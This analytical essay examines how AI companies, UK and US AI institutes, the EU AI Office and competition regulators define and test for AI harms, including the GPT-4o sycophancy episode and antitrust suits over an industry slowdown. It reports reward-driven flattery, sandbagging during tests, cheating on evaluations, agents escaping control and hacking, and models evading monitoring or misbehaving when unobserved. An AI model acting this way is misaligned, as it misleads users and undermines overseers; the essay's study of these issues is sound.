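OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger make it hard for some harms to qualify. Staff must be able to measure the capability, and it must have a plausible path to severe harm, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

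An engineered epidemic meets all of these criteria. Suppose instead that flattery by a chatbot led one user in 100,000 to a grave injury in a year. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience in spring 2025 at 500 million people a week, so this hypothetical rate would mean 5,000 injuries, enough to count as severe. The danger would still probably not qualify. The injuries would happen one at a time in different places, and the company could prevent more by withdrawing the model. People could also get flattery from other people before 2021. A capability test would be a poor predictor too, because it measures whether a model can do difficult things, and flattery is something a model tends to do.

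Companies have good reasons to keep their lists of risks short. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other safety work covers lesser harms. Outsiders can also hold a company to a few clear thresholds more easily. But even the risks that suit such thresholds are getting harder to measure. In a February notice, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

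The format also assesses each company separately. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether rival models are just as capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. This is reasonable for Google, but if every company reasons the same way, the total risk can grow without any of them exceeding its own limit. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. When it rewrote its policy in 2026, it separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because a developer that paused by itself might leave AI development to less careful ones.

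### What company researchers publish

Frameworks are statements of intent, so it helps to compare them with the research that company staff produce. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used an OpenAI language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. Company papers concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

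They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-stakes uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). After dividing the credit for joint papers, they counted 67 such papers from companies, about 4% of the companies' total, and 217 from the universities, or 6% of theirs.

The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, and only about 16% of those concerned safety and reliability, so no single safety topic could have reached a large share. The comparison with universities is more informative, and it gives only modest support to the idea that commercial motives keep companies away from these subjects. University researchers seldom wrote about them either, even though they have no commercial products to protect. Strauss and colleagues argue that outsiders lack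 the data to study these subjects, which is probably part of the explanation.

Papers on behavioural problems such as sycophancy, addiction and persuasion made up about 0.4% of both company and university output, and none dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Misinformation was the subject of about 1.5% of university papers and 0.5% of company papers, while hallucinations and other factual or coding errors were the subject of 0.8% of university papers and 1.6% of company papers. Customers notice when a model makes things up, so a company has a commercial reason to study such errors. It has much less reason to study false stories that its customers spread to other people. The counts are small (eight company papers on misinformation and 24 on errors), so the difference is only weak evidence that the working mandate affects what companies study.

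The study also has more basic limits. Its keyword searches miss papers that use other words. The researchers excluded system cards, the safety reports that companies issue with new models, and had no access to unpublished work. They found that published research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. A company could therefore be studying persuasion intensively and have no papers in the sample.

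Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a philosophy that prioritizes unlikely but catastrophic futures. The two are hard to separate because people with that philosophy founded or joined several of the companies and helped write their mandates. They would still call for different remedies, since a change in liability law might alter the incentives but would do little to change what safety researchers believe matters most.

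### A model that flattered its users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It is a form of misalignment, and OpenAI's published principles for its models explicitly discourage it. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

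OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this came about. In one stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The model behaved much like Holmström and Milgrom's employee, who neglects whatever the bonus leaves out.

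The update then went through several checks. It scored well on standard question sets on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and this model's users had done nothing malicious. OpenAI also had tests for deception and hallucination, but staff used them mainly to track progress. Its checks for severe risks covered dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

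Two checks might have caught the problem. In one, experts tried the model by hand, and some reported that it "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style. In the other, a small group of ordinary users tried the new version and liked it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the favourable numbers, and it decided to launch the new version.

The trial with users was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. It measured success partly by thumbs-up clicks, which the model had just been trained to collect, so a model that had become too eager to please would tend to score well. OpenAI had already noticed the risk. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and research on emotional reliance was under way. But no launch test measured sycophancy. The company wrote of "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics".

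OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday its staff could see a problem, and that night they changed the model's system prompt. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. No regulator could have acted that fast. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them exactly.

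All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, published a week after the launch, but it reflects badly enough on the company to be fairly credible. OpenAI had issued its revised Preparedness Framework only ten days before the update was complete. It responded to the problem by changing its ordinary launch review and did not change its list of severe risks. That is reasonable if flattery is a product fault, but less so if enough people come to depend on the product.

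### Eight states sue

American state governments have since treated it as a matter for consumer law. Florida was the first to sue OpenAI, on June 1, 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. PPC Land reported that the complaint also quotes OpenAI's 2025 statements about GPT-4o's sycophancy. A company's admission of a failure can evidently be used as evidence against it, which gives other companies a reason to publish less.

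On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their state courts. Their central argument, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), is that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. The states want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some of their demands would also restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

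That last demand is surprising in a consumer case. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI* (2026) reported that the states had combined their claims about harm to teenagers with claims about rogue models that hacked other companies and lied to users. The allegation that OpenAI misled the public about how well it tests its products connects the two. A consumer protection office can therefore take up misalignment if it can describe it as a false promise to customers. This approach would not work if a company had made no promises about safety, or if nobody had bought anything.

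OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that policy should apply to the whole industry rather than to one company. The company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and AsiaOne noted that the states' allegations might all predate it. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. OpenAI also said it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident in which an AI agent hacked another AI company.

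### Who looked first?

The companies' best defence is that they found and published many kinds of misalignment before any outside body looked for them. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. Anthropic's researchers had also published work on sycophancy before OpenAI's April 2025 update.

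The companies also publish material that a purely commercial firm would have little reason to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes more than 60 pages to whether its models might be misaligned. It argues that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour would very likely have been noticed. It also lists ways this could be wrong, for example if models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

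Being the first to find a fault is weaker evidence about a company's mandate than it seems, because outsiders usually cannot examine a model until its developer lets them. Almost any company that looked would have been first. A better sign of commitment is that the companies looked for and disclosed embarrassing faults when they could have kept quiet. But outsiders cannot count the results the companies chose not to publish, and OpenAI did not include a test for sycophancy in its launch process even though Anthropic had already published work on it.

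## What do government AI safety institutes test for?

Government safety institutes are the outsiders that AI developers most often allow to examine a model before release. They mostly test for dangers that a security official would recognize, such as help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, and increasingly for signs that a model could escape human control. In 2025, ministers in the UK and the US renamed their institutes and rewrote the institutes' official mandates. This is the closest thing to an experiment on AI mandates, because the wording changed within a day while much else stayed the same. The UK institute, for instance, kept its chair, chief scientist and chief technology officer.

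### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023. He said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Within three months the institute had chosen four subjects for its tests (AI Safety Institute, 2024): misuse of models for cyber, chemical and biological attacks; effects on individuals and society; systems that act autonomously; and the strength of safeguards.

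Its staff also ran an experiment on bias. They invented profiles of teenagers, varied the teenager's sex and the parents' occupations, and had a language model recommend a career as a friend might. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. With less affluent parents, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

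On February 14, 2025, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change".

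Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the team's "essential remit and the priorities that they have always focused on". He said his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which helps organizations check the AI they adopt. Kyle (2025) also wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that future risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users.

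"Always" is hard to reconcile with Sunak's launch speech or the career experiment. But the work on bias seems to have faded before Kyle's announcement. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute, still under its old name, described its work on societal impacts as covering manipulation and whether AI gives safe advice, and didn't mention bias. Kyle was partly formalizing a choice that staff had already made.

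Kyle's assurance about other programmes is only a partial answer. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports people who develop remedies for bias, which is different from testing an unreleased model for it, and Kyle didn't name anyone who would do that testing.

### What the UK institute published before and after

The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 25 blog posts from February 2024 until its renaming and 72 from then until the end of October 2026. These posts and the institute's May 2025 research agenda show reasonably well what changed.

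| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Studies of career advice and generated images | No posts |
| Persuasion and misinformation | Among the testing priorities | Large studies of persuasion and of voters who consult chatbots |
| Emotional reliance | A study of whether people want human-like AI | Research on emotional bonds with chatbots, and on sycophancy |
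| Alignment and loss of control | Tests of autonomous agents, plans for safety cases | About 18 posts |
| Crime other than hacking | No posts | New team, with work on fraud and child sexual abuse images |
| Interacting AI agents | No posts | Named as a large-scale risk to monitor |

Bias is the only subject that clearly disappeared. Misinformation, which Sunak had mentioned alongside it, remained, as did emotional reliance. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* includes laboratory studies of one-sided emotional bonds with AI systems and lists "widespread human overreliance" among the risks the institute's staff intended to model. The institute also funded an outside project on how the makers of AI companions design them to shape people's feelings, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers at Trinity’s AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant*.

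Work on alignment grew after the renaming. Before it, only one or two posts dealt mainly with models that act against people's intentions or with ways of controlling them, but afterwards about a quarter did. The later posts cover models that hide their abilities during tests, models that might sabotage safety research, and cheating by models, which staff found in all of the institute's evaluations of hacking ability. By February 2026 the institute and its partners had put £27 million into a fund for outside alignment research. That is a large sum compared with the institute's own budget, which is £66 million a year according to the AI Security Institute's website.

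On November 29, 2026, the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI companies using AI to build their next models. Burnham read from the letter in a committee hearing, which Byrne (2026) transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the letter, the institute warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", a concern more typical of alignment researchers than of police officers.

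On this evidence, renaming the institute had little effect, but creating a new team had a considerable one. The new research on crime came with staff and a partner, the Home Office. We would expect this if the working mandate matters more than the formal one, but also if the renaming was mainly for show and ministers never meant to redirect anyone except the new team.

The comparison has serious weaknesses, though. Models became far more capable between 2024 and 2026, and their misbehaviour became harder to ignore, so alignment work might have grown whatever the institute was called. Many of the early posts were announcements, and the institute began 2024 with about two dozen researchers. It also withholds sensitive work. A better test would compare it with institutes in other countries that kept the word "safety" in their names and faced the same new models.

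### The US institute and its three names

The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. In late 2024, its staff and the UK AI Safety Institute jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The US staff also began studying agent hijacking before their institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

On June 3, 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The statement gave CAISI six duties, none of which mentions safety. They include writing voluntary security guidelines with industry, comparing American AI with that of adversaries,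 and looking for backdoors in foreign systems. Another duty, unusual for a testing body, is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

Some supporters of the old institute were relieved. MacKenzie's article for an American advocacy group, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, included a statement welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

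The centre's published work did change after the renaming. Since then, the models it has assessed by name in its NIST news listings have come from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Z.ai. This matches its new duty to assess adversaries' systems, and is better evidence that a mandate influences testing than anything in the British case. But DeepSeek's rise in early 2025 would have interested an American testing body whatever its mandate. Published reports are also a poor guide to how much the centre tests American models in private.

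In autumn 2026 CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The US government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The centre's six duties are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

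This second renaming left the centre's six duties unchanged, so it helps show whether a new name alone affects the centre's work. The centre has since published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of models. A more likely cause than the new name is that several AI agents had got out of control during tests that summer, including at the UK institute.

### Can a risk be demonstrable before it happens?

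The centre is to focus its national security evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a phrase that appears in both sets of duties.

The phrase presumably means that testers can demonstrate an ability that would make the harm possible, such as a model guiding a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure. It cannot mean that the harm must already have occurred, because testers already assess the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic without one having happened.

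Some of the risk of losing control over AI would qualify on the same terms. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate on tests of the skills needed to copy themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models could also sometimes underperform on purpose when testers told them to. But in December 2025 the institute had no evidence that models spontaneously tried to copy themselves or underperform.

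Whether a model *would* do something is much harder to demonstrate than whether it could. One success proves an ability. A tendency may show itself once in thousands of runs, and no number of uneventful runs quite rules it out. Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and it never misbehaves. The usual statistical bound, at 95% confidence, still allows a true rate of about 0.3%:

1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

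If people used the model a million times a day under similar conditions, an incident rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 incidents a day. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests. The UK institute's research agenda questions that assumption. It lists models that misbehave too rarely for a small sample to catch, and models that misbehave only after detecting that they are not being tested.

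A strict standard of evidence can therefore keep a risk off the agenda because no test for it exists, even though only work on the risk would produce that test. Much the same happened with fire damage among the war planners Eden studied.

A mandate can also be too broad. A small testing body that took up every conceivable danger would do nothing well, and the word "demonstrable" gives its staff a reason to decline some work. "Such as" also leaves them some room. The worst of the difficulty has eased since September 28, 2026, when the UK institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attacked software suppliers without permission more often than the company's earlier models had. CAISSI's staff could fairly call that risk demonstrable. It would still be hard to apply the term to slower or more diffuse failures, such as a model giving subtly self-serving advice.

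### A body with legal powers

The European Commission's AI Office does similar work, but with legal powers. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand information about a general-purpose model, get access to evaluate it, and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

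The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include serious effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies can sign it as a way of showing that they comply with the Act, and those that sign its safety chapter must always assess four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
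- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- cyberattacks on a large scale
- harmful manipulation, which distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

They must also look for other systemic risks on their own. An early draft of the code also put large-scale discrimination on the main list. The final version mentions discriminatory bias only as one of many model tendencies that could create a systemic risk.

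An office that works under a law about rights as well as safety arrived at nearly the same short list as a British institute whose minister had just removed bias from its remit. Their mandates can't easily explain the similarity, which probably comes from shared expertise. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code and sits on the UK institute's advisory board. The law affects what the Commission can do about the four risks much more than it affects which risks are on the list.

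### Testing by permission

Neither the UK institute nor CAISI can compel a company to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that giving the UK institute this power would take new legislation.

On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the models from the UK institute until American officials had tested them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The institute got its access back after 17 days, but by then the public had been using the new models for more than a week.

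This dependence could also affect what an institute looks for, since staff who need a company's goodwill have a reason to avoid tests that would embarrass it. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, responded to the British renaming by arguing that evaluators must be insulated from industry partnerships. The press release announcing the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. There is little sign of timidity so far. The UK institute published its unflattering result on GPT-6 Astra during the dispute over access. However, outsiders cannot know which tests staff never proposed.

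### One model at a time

The institutes' main testing tool also limits what they test for. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* describes Inspect, the UK institute's testing software, as letting testers assess "specific capabilities of individual models" and score them. Several other institutes also use Inspect. A company needs a score for each model when deciding whether to release it, but these scores reveal little about what happens when agents from several companies bargain with one another or share a workspace.

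Testing combinations of models quickly becomes unmanageable. Twenty models make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before anyone varies the instructions, the tools or the number of copies. The UK institute's staff know about the gap, and their agenda includes the risk that interacting agents destabilize markets or communications. It also includes tests of whether models can coordinate or pass hidden messages. Much of the work on those tests concerns AI systems inside the developers' companies, where coordinated models might evade monitoring.

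The institute's choice of models further limits which risks it can see. In 2024 it said it could not test every released model and would pick those most likely to be dangerous, judging partly by how much computing power had gone into training. That filter is sensible for finding models that could help with weapons, but it would miss a companion app built on a small model, no matter how attached its users became.

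### Is the narrower focus a mistake?

Critics of the British renaming mostly objected to dropping bias from the institute's remit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on technology and society, told The Independent that the change risked neglecting harms the government had promised to tackle through the institute. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics.

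The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, replied in effect that nothing had been lost, because the focus had been on security from the start. A better defence is that its technical staff are scarce and few others can do their work. Only a government body can easily combine early access to models with secret knowledge about weapons. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like ministers to widen the institute's job to include support for private AI testing firms, but they also warn against overstretching its technical staff.

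The best-known scandals also support the critics less than they might seem to. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, for instance, the harm came from how a tax authority used risk scores and treated the families it suspected. Testing a general-purpose model before release would not have prevented that harm. A regulator or court that can examine the authority is better placed to handle such cases.

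The career-advice experiment is different because the bias was in the model and would carry over to every product built on it. The test required no secret knowledge and probably not much staff time. Dropping tests like that saved the institute little, and developers now have less reason to expect a government tester to check for such bias.

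## What do competition regulators count as harm from AI?

Competition regulators ask whether a merger or business practice weakens rivalry enough to leave buyers with higher prices, worse products or less choice. UK merger law calls this a "substantial lessening of competition", and the American wording is very similar. Regulators look at how companies deal with one another and with customers, and seldom test AI models.

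To apply the test to a merger, officials compare the market they expect with it to the market they expect without it. They work out which products customers would switch between, then each company's share of sales. The US merger guidelines of 2023 use the sum of the squared shares as a measure of concentration. Suppose five AI companies each have 20% of a market:

5 × 20² = 2,000

If two of them merge, the sum becomes:

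40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800

The guidelines presume harm if a merger raises the sum by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. The two companies would therefore have to show that their merger would not harm competition.

Under this test, regulators can treat safety as part of a product's quality. If customers want a chatbot that keeps their files private, and a merger ends competition between two companies to offer one, a regulator can count that as harm. Harm to people who bought nothing is much harder to count. If a model escaped its developer's control and disabled a hospital's computers, the patients might never have been customers of any AI company, so competition for customers would have given them little protection.

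### The risks on the regulators' lists

In May 2023 the CMA opened a review of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. It acknowledged that AI also raised questions of safety, security, copyright, privacy and human rights, but said that the government and other regulators were considering many of these. This division of labour was sensible, although the UK's AI Safety Institute did not exist yet.

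The CMA's update of April 2024 named three main risks. Companies that control scarce inputs, such as computing power and data, could withhold them from rivals. Companies that already dominate a consumer or business market could use that position to steer customers towards their own AI services. Partnerships could strengthen companies that are already powerful. The CMA had found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

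The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shares enforcement of competition law with the Justice Department and has a separate consumer-protection inquiry into AI companies. In January 2025 its staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud computing. FTC staff worried that such deals could leave other developers short of computing power and engineers, make it harder for the developers in the deals to switch suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lacked.

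Both lists concern power over markets rather than political power. They also include some things that a safety researcher might welcome. For example, a cloud company that can cut off a developer's computing power threatens competition, but it is also one of the few outsiders that could stop a dangerous training run.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, and took him back within days. Many people who worried about AI safety saw this as a test of whether a non-profit board could restrain a frontier AI company. The CMA instead asked whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had material influence but not control, so there was no merger for it to investigate.

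### Racing and rivalry

Many alignment researchers consider competition between developers dangerous in itself. Suppose two companies each have a nearly finished model, and both think it needs three more months of safety work. If both wait, each earns 10. If both launch now, each earns only 8, because an accident would hurt the whole industry. If one launches while the other waits, the first earns 14 and the second earns 4. Each company earns more by launching, whatever the other does, so both launch and earn 8 instead of 10.

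In a paper on cooperation in AI development, Amanda Askell and colleagues argued that competitive pressure creates a collective action problem. Company staff have described the same pressure. According to the AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 people signed a statement arguing that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

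The same numbers also apply to a price-fixing cartel. If "wait" means keeping the price high and "launch" means cutting it, both sellers would gain from a binding promise not to compete. Competition law is meant to prevent that promise, because buyers benefit from the price cuts. A genuine safety delay differs because it also protects outsiders, but a regulator can't easily tell from the agreement itself whether a delay would do so.

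Competition can also make companies more careful. The EU's antitrust chief said it reduces AI risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Amodei has described one way this could happen. Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But he also thinks commercial competition drives a race to the bottom. His mechanism depends on whether recruits, customers or journalists can see the practice, so it would do less to prevent faults that nobody outside the company notices.

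The other difficulty is deciding who would set the pace. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that an unrestrained race for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but noted that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for a slowdown. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026) argued that competitors allowed to agree on a rate of innovation would choose the most profitable one, which would almost certainly be much too slow.

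### What if rivals agree to delay a release?

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so a court would first ask whether the companies had made an agreement. If each company decided independently to wait, they made no agreement.

If the companies had agreed, the court would have to choose how to judge the agreement. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. But courts treat a few kinds, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", so the companies get no chance to justify them. A promise by rivals not to release their models looks a lot like a limit on output.

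*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) shows that the legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on how companies arrange it. It considers a scheme designed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and the others would stop work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. If every pause is voluntary, the legal risk is low, but a company that pauses alone achieves little. If the companies sign an agreement to pause, a court might find it illegal per se. Each company could instead sign a contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

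Notification, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to work, but they are also strong evidence of an agreement.

Safety may not be much of a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Because Congress had decided that competition was good, a defendant could not justify restricting it by arguing that it was harmful. AI companies would probably do better to argue that their agreement improved competition, for instance by helping buyers compare the safety of different models.

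Hovenkamp prefers a standard-setting organization, in which companies, and sometimes governments, agree on technical requirements for a product. Members can agree not to deploy something the organization has found unsafe. Courts usually judge these organizations under the rule of reason and defer to their experts, as when they upheld one organization's standards for commercial refrigerators. But makers of steel electrical conduit once organized votes in a fire-safety body to keep out plastic conduit, regardless of its merits, and large AI companies could likewise write a standard that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. A limit on how fast anyone may improve a model also differs from a refrigerator standard, which covers a finished product, and is closer to the bare agreement that Hovenkamp thinks courts would reject.

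Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues more optimistically that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Much remains uncertain because courts have not dealt with a risk quite like this one. Felstead thinks a judge might be more lenient about pauses triggered by tests, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any transaction. Hovenkamp also accepts that a powerful enough threat might change the courts' position. A company's lawyers would still have to warn of years in court, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

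Official guidance would help. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) said in July that the agencies were still working on an update. A law requiring companies to stop at specified danger levels would help more, because companies would not be conspiring by obeying it.

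The 2023 guidance on environmental agreements from Britain's CMA is a possible model. It lets companies that cooperate to fight climate change count the benefits to all UK consumers, not only those who buy the products. Similar guidance for AI accidents would let the CMA consider the patients in the hospital example.

### Subscribers sue over a slowdown

These questions reached a court in September 2026. On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He accepted that parts of the plan would be "legally challenging". He wrote that the US government need not take part in the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed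 with his proposals the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Two days after the essay, Altman said the work did not have to wait for an exemption or new legislation, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

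On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their models more slowly than they would have under competition, which makes a subscription less valuable. This is an ordinary claim of lower quality for the same price. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order on behalf of all paying subscribers. By early October, the court had not certified them to represent that group (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

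In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reported that the subscribers object to "collective restraint". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies governed its safety.

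Their case rests almost entirely on public statements. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway. Their weakest point may be the claim that the companies reached an agreement, because praising an essay is not obviously a promise to do anything. The weeks of joint work that Lehane confirmed could matter more, depending on what the companies discussed. Whatever the court decides, the case gives executives a reason not to ask publicly whether a safety plan is legal.

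Some people in Washington had been trying to reduce that uncertainty before the suit. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to add an exemption to defence legislation.

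Others were suspicious. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a "ruse". By October the Trump administration was calling it "moat-digging", or building barriers against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials whose job is to find cartels would probably react this way whether the request was sincere or cynical.

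The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) collected antitrust experts' views on whether safety cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge their plan. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another objected to weighing lost competition against other benefits, partly because this was "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies". That expert thought competition officials should not judge whether a slowdown would make people safer, but did not deny that it could. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel, so the answers are not a survey of the profession.

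### Pricing agents that never conspire

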